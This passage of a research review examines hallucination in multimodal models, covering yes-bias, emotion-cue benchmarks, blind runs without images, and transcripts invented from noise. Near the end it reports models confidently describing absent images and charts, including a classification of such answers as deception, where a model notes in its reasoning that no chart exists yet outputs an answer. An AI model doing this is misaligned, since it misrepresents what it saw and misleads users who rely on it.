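Comparisons of long and short answers are harder to interpret. In Wang and Li's study, answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters, against 402 for answers without errors. But the long answers were mostly reports and diagnoses, which leave more room for error, while the short ones were mostly replies to yes/no questions. The study also counted findings that a model missed as errors. The pattern is weaker when models are compared with each other. GPT-5.1 (2025) averaged 1,725 characters per answer and Gemini 3 Flash (2025) averaged 1,084, yet about 71% of each model's answers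 contained errors. Rohrbach and colleagues likewise found no clear link between a system's average caption length and how often it invented things.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers from Mistral, a text-only model, also tended to be longer than correct ones, so length and error can be linked even without an image.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which puts much more of their own text between the image and the answer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such models with the versions of Qwen2.5-VL they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on five tests of perception. Their attention weights, which the network uses to combine information from different tokens, were also lower for the image and higher for the text of the instructions. Making the reasoning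 longer increased this shift.

Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that longer reasoning makes models rely more on language priors. But in their own results, accuracy on perception questions first rose and then fell as they lengthened a given model's reasoning. Forcing a model to skip its reasoning, by leaving the thinking section empty, also lowered accuracy. If each additional word simply made the model rely less on the image, the shortest reasoning should have been the most accurate.

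Training could explain part of the gap, because models that learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning did worse than models trained with reinforcement learning alone. The comparison with Qwen2.5-VL therefore doesn't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the longer text. Some errors were simple misreadings, such as counting four people as three.

Other studies of reasoning partly agree. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that reasoning helps with difficult problems, but that long reasoning can lead to mistakes on basic visual questions, an effect it calls "visual forgetting". *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) argues that earlier work on reasoning length is mostly correlational and leaves the mechanism largely unexplained. In its tests, models paid more attention to the relevant part of the image when they answered correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating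 Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) traces invented details mainly to associative steps, in which a model moves from what is in the picture to what might go with it. If that is right, whether a model invents details depends more on the kind of reasoning than on the amount.

Most of these explanations depend on attention, but *ThinkWise* (2026) cautions that attention weights don't directly measure whether a model perceived something correctly. A model may need only a little attention to the image to register a dry cheek. The Prelim Attention Score, which tracks attention to the words a model has already written, has the same limitation.

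### From an invention to its cause

Of the measures used on free descriptions, only the consistency scores compare what models invent with what text alone would predict, and they show only a correlation. The more recent *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) analysed 5,000 descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) and found that the words for invented objects depended less on the image than the words for real ones. The paper concludes that language priors are largely responsible, but this result doesn't establish the cause either. When a picture contains no fork, the word "fork" has less in the image to depend on, whatever made the model write it.

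The X-ray results are ambiguous in the same way. Models often invented common findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and missed 75% of fractures, which were rare in the data. Either a strong prior or weak vision combined with a sensible estimate of which findings are common would produce this pattern.

The fork comparison could be repeated for tears. A language model given only "The man looks sad and is wiping" will probably rank "tears" among the most likely next words, which would show that the text was enough to suggest the word. To show that the text overrode the picture, researchers would also need evidence that the network had detected that the man's eyes were dry, as the image model had roughly detected that the fork was missing.

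Free descriptions also record only what a model happens to mention. A model may not mention tears when describing a man, yet still answer yes when asked whether his tears show that he is sad.

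## Questions about cues that are absent

Researchers can ask a model about a false detail instead of waiting for the model to mention one. They choose something that is missing from the input but often accompanies something in it, such as a fork when the picture shows broccoli, and ask whether it is there. A model that relies on what usually appears together will say yes, but so will a model that says yes to everything, which is why these tests also include questions whose correct answer is yes.

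This format needs no judge model, and a question can be about a clenched fist or a sob as easily as a chair. Its drawback is that the question puts the false detail into the prompt, so the detail becomes part of the text the model uses to predict its answer.

### Absent objects and sounds

POPE, a test that Li and colleagues published in 2023, made the format standard for photographs. Half of its questions concern objects in the picture. The other half concern absent objects, chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. If a model makes more mistakes about the third group than about the random objects, its expectations about which objects appear together probably contribute to the errors. Several models of that time answered yes to nearly every question, so their errors revealed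 little about any particular object.

AVHBench extended the idea to video with sound. Its questions test whether a model can tell if a visible object is making a noise, and if an audible one can be seen. SpurLens, from 2025, automates the search for cues that lead a model to report an absent object. A language model lists things that may accompany the object, and a detector sorts pictures by whether they contain those things. SpurLens then compares how often a multimodal model falsely reports the object in pictures with and without each cue.

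Leng and colleagues took their pairs from the captions of large training datasets. To measure how often two things go together, they divided the number of captions that mention both by the sum of the captions that mention each:

score = |A and B| / (|A| + |B|)

If 1,000 captions mentioned a dog, 600 mentioned barking and 400 mentioned both, the score would be 400/(1,000 + 600), or 0.25. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two always appear together. Some of the questions instead concern things that are common in the captions.

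The CMM benchmark has 200 samples for each type of error. One type uses sound alone, as when a dog whimpers and the question asks about barking. Another combines picture and sound, as in a clip with birdsong but no visible trees. Each sample comes with one question about something present and one about something absent. The table shows how often five models from 2024 or earlier answered yes to each kind of question, so the second figure in each pair is an error rate.

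| Model | Video only: present / absent | Audio only: present / absent | Video and audio: present / absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0% / 9.5% | 94.0% / 85.5% | 86.0% / 33.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 93.5% / 10.0% | 88.5% / 60.5% | 88.5% / 29.5% |
| Reka Core | 87.0% / 5.5% | 25.0% / 24.0% | 76.7% / 14.9% |
| GroundingGPT | 95.5% / 63.5% | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 82.0% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 75.0% / 14.0% | 77.5% / 6.0% | 78.0% / 2.0% |

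GroundingGPT answered yes to every audio question, so its perfect score on present sounds is not evidence that it can detect them. Reka Core erred in the opposite direction, answering no for three quarters of the sounds that were present. Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative case, because its errors did not come from a general tendency to answer yes. It answered yes for 85.5% of absent sounds but only 9.5% of absent visual cues.

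The mixed clips allow a closer comparison because the questions about sights and sounds come from the same kind of co-occurrence. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly denied 90% of the absent sights and 44% of the absent sounds. If only the strength of the association mattered, the two figures should be similar. Leng and colleagues attribute the difference to training data in which pictures dominate. Such data could strengthen a model's priors about sound, but it could equally leave the model worse at recognizing sounds. Telling a whimper from a bark is also a fine distinction, and a model with poor audio encoding might fail at it without any influence from text.

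The size of the language model made little difference on questions about absent visual cues. PLLaVA, a video model, correctly answered "no" to 93.0%, 96.5% and 94.5% of these questions with language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, respectively. Leng and colleagues take this as evidence that errors on these questions come from co-occurrence in paired data. But the scores are so close to the maximum that a modest effect of size would be hard to see.

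### From objects to emotional cues

Chaubey and colleagues applied the same approach to cues. Their benchmark, EmoReAlM, contains 4,000 questions about 2,649 clips from DFEW, a collection of film scenes averaging about three and a half seconds. People had labelled each scene with one emotion.

Chaubey and colleagues had GPT-4o describe eight frames from each clip and had an audio version of GPT-4o describe the sound. GPT-4o then tried to name the emotion from each description, to check whether the picture or the sound conveyed it. Finally, GPT-4o wrote the questions from the descriptions and the emotion label.

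In one clip, a man comes out of a building, raises his arms, yawns and laughs. Bicycles stand outside, and the label is happiness. The yes/no questions about this clip include:

- whether his relaxed expression suggests joy (yes, a real and relevant cue)
- whether the bicycles support his happiness (no, a spurious association)
- whether his clapping suggests happiness (no, an invented cue, since he never claps)

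EmoReAlM has 1,548 such questions about single cues, which Chaubey and colleagues call a stress test. The answer to half of them is yes. Just over 400 are about invented cues, and about 360 are about irrelevant details. The rest of the benchmark consists of four-choice questions and questions about whether picture and sound convey the same emotion.

For an invented cue, GPT-4o was instructed to name something generally associated with the emotion but absent from its description of the clip. The questions therefore draw on a language model's own associations with emotions such as happiness or anger. This makes them better suited to testing expectations learned from text than CMM's questions, whose pairs come from captions of pictures and sounds.

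One risk is that a detail GPT-4o left out of its description may still be in the clip. With eight frames for three and a half seconds, a quick gesture can fall between two of them. Chaubey and colleagues chose eight after a trial on another set of clips, in which using sixteen frames did not make the descriptions any closer to human ones.

Chaubey and colleagues filtered out bad questions in two steps. First, they dropped any question that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen 2.5 all answered correctly from the text alone. Then 471 people watched clips and answered 5,400 of the remaining questions. The researchers kept those for which most participants chose the intended answer, and corrected another 41 by hand.

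The human check was needed because the majority of participants chose the intended answer for only 719 of 1,000 questions about single visual cues, and no participant chose it for 155. For questions about sounds, the majority chose the intended answer for 806 of 1,000. Participants saw English subtitles, which the models in the main comparison did not get, so questions about a character's words were easier for people, particularly in clips that were not in English.

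### What the models accepted

Three models rejected invented cues less often than the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen 2.5 Omni (2025) rejected 28.1% of the invented sounds and 30.1% of the invented visual cues. Audio Flamingo 3 (2025), which takes only sound, rejected 8.7% of the sounds. InternVL 3.5 (2025), which takes only pictures, rejected 41.8% of the visual cues.

These figures are easier to interpret next to the models' answers about real cues. In their appendix, Chaubey and colleagues define "precision" as accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and "recall" as accuracy on questions whose answer is no, which are not the usual meanings of these terms. By these measures, Audio Flamingo 3 accepted 97% of the real audio cues but also 88% of the false ones. Qwen 2.5 Omni accepted 96% of the real visual cues and 60% of the false ones. The next table splits the false cues into spurious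 and invented.

| Model | Type of cue | Real cues accepted | Spurious cues accepted | Invented cues accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Omni (2025) | Sound | 90.4% | 46.6% | 71.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (2025) | Sound | 96.7% | 84.3% | 91.3% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 (2024) | Sound | 60.6% | 38.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni (2025) | Visual | 96.4% | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL (2025) | Visual | 98.6% | 35.3% | 58.2% |
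| InternVL 3.5 (2025) | Visual | 91.6% | 49.6% | 58.2% |

VideoLLaMA 2 accepted invented sounds slightly more often than real ones. For sounds that suited the emotion, its answer apparently did not depend on whether the sound was in the clip.

### How much of this is yes-bias?

Yes-bias is a tendency to answer yes whatever the input shows. EmoReAlM's questions about whether picture and sound convey the same emotion give a rough indication of its size, because they mention no invented cue. When the emotions did not match, Qwen 2.5 Omni still answered yes 79% of the time. This is at least as high as its error rate on invented cues, so yes-bias may account for much of that error.

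Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate bias from the ability to tell things apart, allows a rough estimate. It assumes that each question produces some amount of internal support for "yes", and that the model says yes when the support exceeds a threshold. The support varies from question to question along a bell curve. For real cues the curve sits further to the right, and the distance between the two curves, called d′, measures how well the model distinguishes real cues from invented ones:

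d′ = z(real cues accepted) − z(invented cues accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For Qwen 2.5 Omni's answers about visual cues, d′ is 1.80 − 0.52 = 1.28. If the model's threshold were exactly halfway between the two curves, it would accept about 26% of the invented cues instead of 70%, but it would also miss about 26% of the real ones instead of 4%.

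By this estimate, yes-bias accounts for about 44 of the 70 percentage points, and the remaining 26 arise because the model can't always tell the cues apart. Audio Flamingo 3 is worse at telling them apart. Its d′ is only 0.48, so it would accept about 41% of the invented sounds even with an ideal threshold. VideoLLaMA 2's d′ for questions about sounds is below zero, so no threshold would help.

Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), one of two closed models in the comparison, accepted only 29% of the false visual cues (spurious and invented together), compared with 60% for Qwen 2.5 Omni. But it also accepted only 75% of the real cues, compared with 96% for Qwen 2.5 Omni. The same calculation gives a d′ for these questions of about 1.2 for Gemini and 1.6 for Qwen 2.5 Omni, so Gemini's advantage on false cues seems to come from a stronger tendency to answer no.

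The estimate assumes that both curves have the same spread, and that the real and invented cues would be equally easy to recognise if both were present. More importantly, it cannot separate yes-bias from the language prior. A real frown and an invented sob both suit sadness, so a model that judged cues by how well they suit the emotion would answer yes more often to both. This would have the same effect on the calculation as a lower threshold.

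### What spurious cues add

Spurious cues do not suit the emotion, so they help separate a fixed habit of saying yes from the effect of the question's content. Qwen 2.5 Omni accepted 48% of the spurious visual cues and 70% of the invented ones. A fixed habit would affect both groups equally, so it can explain at most a 48% acceptance rate in each. The other 22 percentage points for invented cues depend on what the question is about.

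A model that checked only whether the detail was in the clip would accept the bicycles and reject the clapping. One that ignored the clip and relied only on whether such a detail usually signals happiness would do the opposite. Nearly every model that Chaubey and colleagues tested leaned towards the second pattern. The clearest exception is the original VideoLLaMA (2023), which rejected invented cues slightly more often than spurious ones. For InternVL 3.5, the gap between the two kinds of question is under nine points, which could be chance with fewer than 200 questions of each kind.

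Chaubey and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a more severe problem than spurious association for models such as Qwen 2.5 Omni. The gap is evidence that text plays a role, since the answers depend on how well the cue suits the emotion. But it could arise even if text never outweighed anything the model saw. The model can reject the question about bicycles from the wording alone, because bicycles are not a sign of happiness. To reject the question about clapping, it has to notice that the man's hands never meet. If it cannot tell, nothing in the wording suggests that the answer is no, so it defaults to yes.

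The text-only filter further complicates the comparison. It removed spurious cues that all three language models classified as irrelevant, which makes the remaining ones harder and narrows the gap. It also removed any invented cues that all three classified as implausible, which widens the gap. Text alone does not reliably answer the remaining questions, so the error rates can't be taken as typical of the questions people would ask.

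The wording is also a problem, because "Does the man clapping suggest his happiness in the video?" assumes that he claps. A cooperative reader might ignore this assumption and answer yes because clapping is a sign of happiness. Khayatan and colleagues' question about the logo on a baseball cap that was not there misled models in the same way.

Some answers, however, go beyond agreeing and state that the absent cue is in the clip. Before Chaubey and colleagues trained their own model against such errors, they asked it whether a speaker's face was red with anger, and it answered that the speaker's red face conveyed anger. In another clip, it confirmed a loud noise when there was only dramatic music and a voice. A test could show how many of the other errors are misunderstandings by first asking "Is the man clapping?" and then separately asking what clapping would suggest.

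### Choosing between four cues

The same benchmark has questions with four answer choices, which yes-bias cannot affect. One asks what the body language of the man outside the building suggests about his feelings. The correct answer is that he raises his hands while yawning. The other choices are that he claps, that he stands next to bicycles, and that the building looks clean and new.

Models do far better in this format. Qwen 2.5 Omni chose the right visual cue 89.2% of the time and the right audio cue 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Audio Flamingo 3, which had accepted 91% of the invented sounds, also scored 76.8%. InternVL 3.5 reached 92.8% on visual cues.

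This is the best indication in EmoReAlM that useful evidence often reached the part of the network that produces the answer. A model without evidence of whether the man clapped or raised his hands could not choose so well, unless the wording gave the answer away. The filter only partly rules this out, since it kept every question that at least one of the three text-only models missed. Choosing between two options is also easier than answering a yes/no question. A model can choose correctly with only slightly more support for the raised hands than for the clapping, while a yes/no answer also requires a threshold for how much support is enough.

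For many clips, then, the model seems to fail yes/no questions because it does not properly use evidence it has. To confirm this, researchers would have to ask the same model about the same invented cue and the same clip in both formats, because the published scores come from different questions.

### Pairs of true and false statements

Xing and colleagues dealt with yes-bias by scoring questions in pairs. Their benchmark, EmotionHallucer, has 2,742 questions, drawn partly from a psychology textbook and partly from reviews, pictures, voice recordings and videos. Each pair consists of a true statement and a version that an annotator altered to make it false. A model gets credit only if it accepts the first and rejects the second. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always says yes or always says no would score zero.

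In one picture, everyone in a group is smiling except a person in a red tie. Qwen2.5-Omni answered "yes" to the false statement that this person looks happy, and gave the correct answer only when the researchers had it describe the picture and explain its answer first. The other people's smiles may have led to the wrong answer, so the error doesn't necessarily come from text.

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 45.1% of the pairs right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.2% and Qwen2.5-Omni 18.7%. Emotion-LLaMA (2024), a model built for emotion recognition, got 15.4%. Xing and colleagues presented the later version of the study at the ICLR 2026 conference. It covers 41 models and also concludes that most of them have substantial problems.

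These scores can be used to calculate how often a model gave the same answer to both statements in a pair. Qwen2.5-Omni accepted the true statement in 52.8% of pairs. This includes 18.7% in which it rejected the false version and 34.1% in which it accepted both. It rejected both in another 44.8%, so it gave the same answer to both statements in 78.9% of pairs. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash is 47%.

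Qwen2.5-Omni leaned strongly toward yes on some kinds of input and strongly toward no on others. These leanings mostly cancel out in the average, so the overall rate shows no yes-bias. The model answered yes to 45% of the questions, and the correct share was 50%.

| Input to Qwen2.5-Omni | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from the psychology textbook | 97.6% | 41.4% | 39.8% |
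| Pictures | 48.0% | 70.7% | 32.7% |
| Voice recordings | 1.4% | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Short videos | 91.7% | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| One-minute videos | 16.4% | 88.1% | 5.5% |

On voice recordings, the model answered no to almost every question. In EmoReAlM, the same model accepted 90% of the real audio cues and 72% of the invented ones. Yes-bias evidently varies with the input, and probably with the form of the question, so it can't be measured once for a model and then subtracted. Xing and colleagues' audio questions are about the emotion in an actor's voice and its intensity, and the scripts do not reveal the emotion. EmoReAlM's questions state an emotion and ask whether a particular sound contributes to it.

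The prompt can also change whether a model leans toward accepting or rejecting statements. Xing and colleagues had models list what they saw and heard, answer, explain the answer and then answer again. On short videos, this led Qwen2.5-Omni to reject 70.1% of false statements, up from 17.4%, but to accept only 51.4% of true ones, down from 91.7%. The share of pairs with both answers right rose from 13.2% to 29.2%. The model became somewhat better at telling true from false, but measuring only its answers to false statements would greatly overstate the improvement.

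It is less clear how much of this concerns invented cues, because Xing and colleagues count them together with overlooked and misread ones. In some of the pairs about cues, the annotators changed one cue and left the emotion alone, which isolates the effect of that cue. In others they changed several cues and the emotion, so a model could reject the false version because the emotion was wrong, without checking any cue. The scores for each kind of input also include statements about which emotion a person feels and how strongly, so they are better evidence about bias than about how often models accept an invented cue, such as a tear.

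Xing and colleagues found that models performed best on textbook knowledge and generally worse on pictures, sound and video. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36.5% of pairs correctly on short videos, compared with 75.5% on textbook knowledge. Models are much better at identifying which cues signal which emotion than at detecting whether those cues are present. Text expectations can influence the answer most when a model has trouble detecting a cue, but poor perception alone would also produce many errors.

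### Asked and unasked

A model may accept an invented cue that it would not have mentioned unprompted. Zeng and colleagues checked free descriptions of 532 clips and found that 6.4% of Qwen2.5-Omni's claims about facial expressions and 10.8% of its claims about actions were unsupported. When asked about invented visual cues in EmoReAlM, the same model accepted 70% of them. For Qwen2.5-VL, 6.1% of claims about facial expressions and 13.3% of claims about actions were unsupported in free descriptions, but the model accepted 58% of the invented cues when asked about them.

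The percentages have different denominators. One is the share of false claims among all the claims a model made, which can be limited to what is easy to see. The other is the share of wrong answers to questions that GPT-4o wrote to induce errors. Qwen2.5-Omni was also one of the judges of its own output. Still, a difference this large suggests that much of the error on direct questions depends on the question mentioning the cue.

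The contrast is smaller for sounds. Qwen2.5-Omni's unprompted claims about sound were unsupported about a quarter of the time, so it often invents sounds even when the question doesn't suggest them. This fits the results from CMM, where Gemini 1.5 Pro also had far more trouble with absent sounds than with absent sights. In EmoReAlM, however, invented sounds misled the audiovisual models about as often as invented visual cues did. Perhaps questions that name a plausible cue mislead the models strongly enough to hide the difference.

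Models built for emotion did worst in the free descriptions. For Emotion-LLaMA, 40.7% of claims about expressions and 77.9% of claims about actions were unsupported. For AffectGPT (2025), the rates were 37.7% and 55.6%. General-purpose models from 2025 did much better, with rates of 4.1% and 10.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Training on emotional descriptions may strengthen the link between an emotion and its usual cues. But Emotion-LLaMA is also older than the general-purpose models, and Xing and colleagues mention its age as a possible reason for its strong yes-bias.

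The newest closed model in these studies is Gemini 2.5. Later models can still be misled by which sights and sounds usually occur together. Wen and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) muted videos of accidents, and it failed to recognise most of them as silent. Unlike EmoReAlM's clips, these videos had no audio evidence to misread.

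## What models report when the image or sound is missing

In a blind run, researchers remove the image or recording that a question is about and leave the wording unchanged, so whatever the model reports can come only from the language prior. A muted video, by contrast, still has a picture that suggests a sound.

In 2016, Goyal and colleagues gave a network questions without the images, but it could only pick a short answer from a list. Current models write paragraphs describing the missing image.

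### Descriptions of pictures nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The paper uses "mirage" for an answer that describes an absent image without expressing doubt. Its test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, licence plates, birds and circuit diagrams. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"

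Each question was sent through the companies' APIs without an image or further instructions. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 (all 2025), and on average they gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time.

With no image provided, Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. For a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Asked which celestial object the image showed, GPT-4.1 (2025) answered Saturn and cited its rings, Gemini 3 Pro answered Mars, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon. The question determined the type of answer, and each model gave a plausible example of that type.

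The rate also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", and most models then described missing images 90 to 100% of the time. This instruction is supposed to make answers about real images more accurate, but it also implies that an image is present.

Models reported missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through the programming interfaces. That difference disappeared when the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1". So the mirage rate partly reflects how readily a model accepts an assumption in the prompt.

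The scoring method also makes the rate approximate. GPT-5 judged the responses only on whether they mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every other response counted as a mirage, even if it answered in general terms and described no picture, but a response that invented a bird and expressed uncertainty about its species would not count.

### 200 diagnoses for each missing scan

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, without providing the image. They repeated this 200 times for each of five image types: moles, heart traces, brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides. Only the random seed changed between runs, so the share of runs with a given diagnosis estimates how likely the model is to give that diagnosis without an image. With 200 runs, an estimate near 50% is accurate to within about seven percentage points.

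"Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most common results, but diseases together were far more common. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Asadi and colleagues see this as a bias towards alarming interpretations.

The prompt may have contributed to that bias. It falsely stated that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis of "my" scan, which people tend to request when something is wrong. Medical images published with a written diagnosis also probably show disease more often than healthy tissue. The answers could therefore be a fair estimate of what such images usually show. They would still be dangerous if a patient's upload failed, because the patient would receive a diagnosis based on no image.

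### Benchmark scores without the pictures

A confident description can be pure invention, but some blind answers are also correct. To measure how many, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models averaged 70 to 80%. Averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

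For three of the benchmarks, they also published how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images. MicroVQA covers microscopy, MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects. Each cell in the table gives accuracy without images, accuracy with images, and the resulting mirage score.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) |
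|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 43.8% / 61.5% (71%) | 44.9% / 63.5% (71%) | 32.1% / 68.8% (47%) |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% / 65.5% (67%) | 49.2% / 65.9% (75%) | 37.9% / 77.8% (49%) |
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% / 76.0% (63%) | 49.6% / 68.0% (73%) | 44.6% / 81.0% (55%) |

These figures do not fully match the paper's main claim that every model's accuracy without images exceeded its gain from having them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. Its gain on MedXpertQA-MM was also larger than its score without images. The counts may come from a different run. Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest scores without images and the highest scores with them.

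The mirage score is also hard to interpret because it includes lucky guesses. MicroVQA has five answer choices, so random guessing scores 20%. Subtracting that 20% from the accuracies with and without images lowers GPT-5.1's mirage score on MicroVQA from 71% to 57%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 47% to 25%. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark on which the researchers used only yes/no questions. If a model were right 75% of the time with the images, guessing at random without them would give it a mirage score of 67%.

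Leaked test questions could raise the score further. All six benchmarks are public, so some questions and answers may be in the models' training data. The researchers' prompts named the benchmark, and in a separate comparison on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, naming it made Gemini 3 Pro's blind answers more accurate. An answer memorized from a leaked test comes from text, but not from an expectation such as the link between sadness and tears.

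Even a perfect mirage score would not show that a model ignores images. If a question about a banana's colour comes with an image of a yellow banana, the model can answer "yellow" from either the text or the image. Its blind accuracy shows that the text was enough, but not which source it used when it had both.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model that cannot take in images. They started with Qwen2.5-3B, a 2024 language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On the benchmark's private test questions, it outscored all the multimodal models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

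Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, because Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA and the test set is private. The model probably learned patterns in how ReXVQA's questions and wrong answers were written. Similar patterns made "tennis" a good guess for sports questions in 2016. The radiologists had not trained on ReXVQA's questions. The result is therefore strong evidence that ReXVQA is a poor test of vision.

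A model with no visual input wrote convincing accounts of what an X-ray showed, including cues it had invented. A detailed and medically sensible explanation is therefore not evidence that a model used the image.

### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark designers often check whether a question needs its image by removing it and asking a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with their own on GPT-5.1. In one condition, they left out the image without saying so. In the other, they told the model that the image was missing and asked for its best guess and a reason.

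GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and it would have to guess. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better without this warning in 23, worse in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two modes, drawing on hidden patterns in the benchmark when a prompt implies that there is an image, and reasoning more cautiously from the question when told that the image is missing.

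They acknowledge that this account of the mechanism is an inference. The instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, so more than one thing changed, and the comparison covers a single model. It does show that a blind run doesn't give one fixed value for the language prior, because a sentence about a missing image is itself part of the prompt.

This also means that a benchmark can pass the usual check and still contain many questions that a model can answer blind.

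### What remains after removing the guessable questions

The researchers' remedy is B-Clean, which removes questions from an existing benchmark in three main steps:

1. Run every model in the comparison without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Compare the models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

An optional step is to train a text-only model on the removed questions, plus the benchmark's training set if it has one, and then remove any remaining questions that model can answer. Asadi and colleagues skipped this step in their own tests.

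B-Clean kept 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on those 240, Gemini 3 Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 63.5% to 22.1%.

Lucky guesses could account for much of the 77% of questions that B-Clean removed. If three models guessed at random among five choices, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a benchmark even if its text contained no clues to the answers.

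The removed questions were easier with the images as well as without them. Given the images, GPT-5.1 answered about 75% of the removed questions correctly, compared with 15% of those that remained. Removing questions at random would leave the average unchanged, so luck doesn't explain the fall in accuracy.

Each model's blind answers to the remaining questions were all wrong, so a model that ignored the pictures and repeated those answers would score zero. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on these questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.8%. Some of the correct answers may be due to random variation between runs, but most must come from the models using the pictures to correct a wrong answer based on text.

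Models rarely answered MicroVQA questions correctly even with the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, slightly below the 20% expected from random guessing, so something may have drawn it towards wrong answers. The cause could be the same text expectation that misled it without the image, or the microscope images could be hard to read and the wrong options well chosen. Researchers could check whether GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answers with and without the image. A close match would suggest that text still decided the answer, though a model that could not read the image would also fall back on text.

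### Missing charts

*Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a similar test that OpenAI ran on its own models. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. Its earlier model o3 (2025) still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports that on a modified version of the test, GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted an answer for 34.3% of the missing charts and GPT-5.2 Thinking for 88.8%.

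OpenAI found that output rules such as "Only output an integer" were part of the reason, because they leave a model no way to report that the chart is missing. With more lenient rules, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 54%, while GPT-5.1's barely changed, at 34.1%. GPT-5.2 seems to give format instructions more weight than GPT-5.1 does, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since it still answered more often under the lenient rules.

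GPT-5.2's expectations about scientific charts probably do not depend much on the output format, so the rate must also measure whether the model answers at all when the chart is missing. The language prior can explain why a model picks 12 rather than 12,000, but not why it gives a number instead of pointing out that there is no chart.

OpenAI classifies these answers as deception, which includes responses that misrepresent the model's own reasoning. On this view, a model may detect in its reasoning that there is no chart but still output an integer instead of reporting the problem.

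*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), describes a broader test by Anthropic, with 500 prompts that had missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) did so in 91.8%. These rates cover more than images, and the prompts may be easier than OpenAI's, so the figures don't show which company's models handle a missing image better.

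### Transcripts of noise

Speech recognition systems had a similar problem before audio language models became common. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of the transcripts it examined, more often for speakers who paused longer. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that can make speech slow and halting.

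*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on recordings without intelligible speech. The benchmark has 5,720 questions about speech, environmental sounds and music. For 192 of them, the question is "What does the speaker say in the recording?" and the correct answer is that there is no speech.

In one published example, six of eleven models given white noise responded with a fluent transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) output "She asked if I had seen the movie." GPT-4o Audio (2024) produced a passage about a crisis in higher education. Only Step-Audio 2 mini (2025) correctly identified the white noise.

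Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models fell back on language priors, but some of the transcripts suggest a more specific source. Qwen2-Audio (2024) output "Kids are talking by the door," one of two sentences that actors read in RAVDESS, a widely used collection of emotional speech. MiMo-Audio (2025) output "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal (2025) output "and subscribe for more videos!", both of which sound like the end of an online video. A language model trained only on text would be unlikely to favor the sentence about the kids. These models probably learned such phrases from recordings paired with transcripts, just as a model can learn from videos that boats and splashing occur together.

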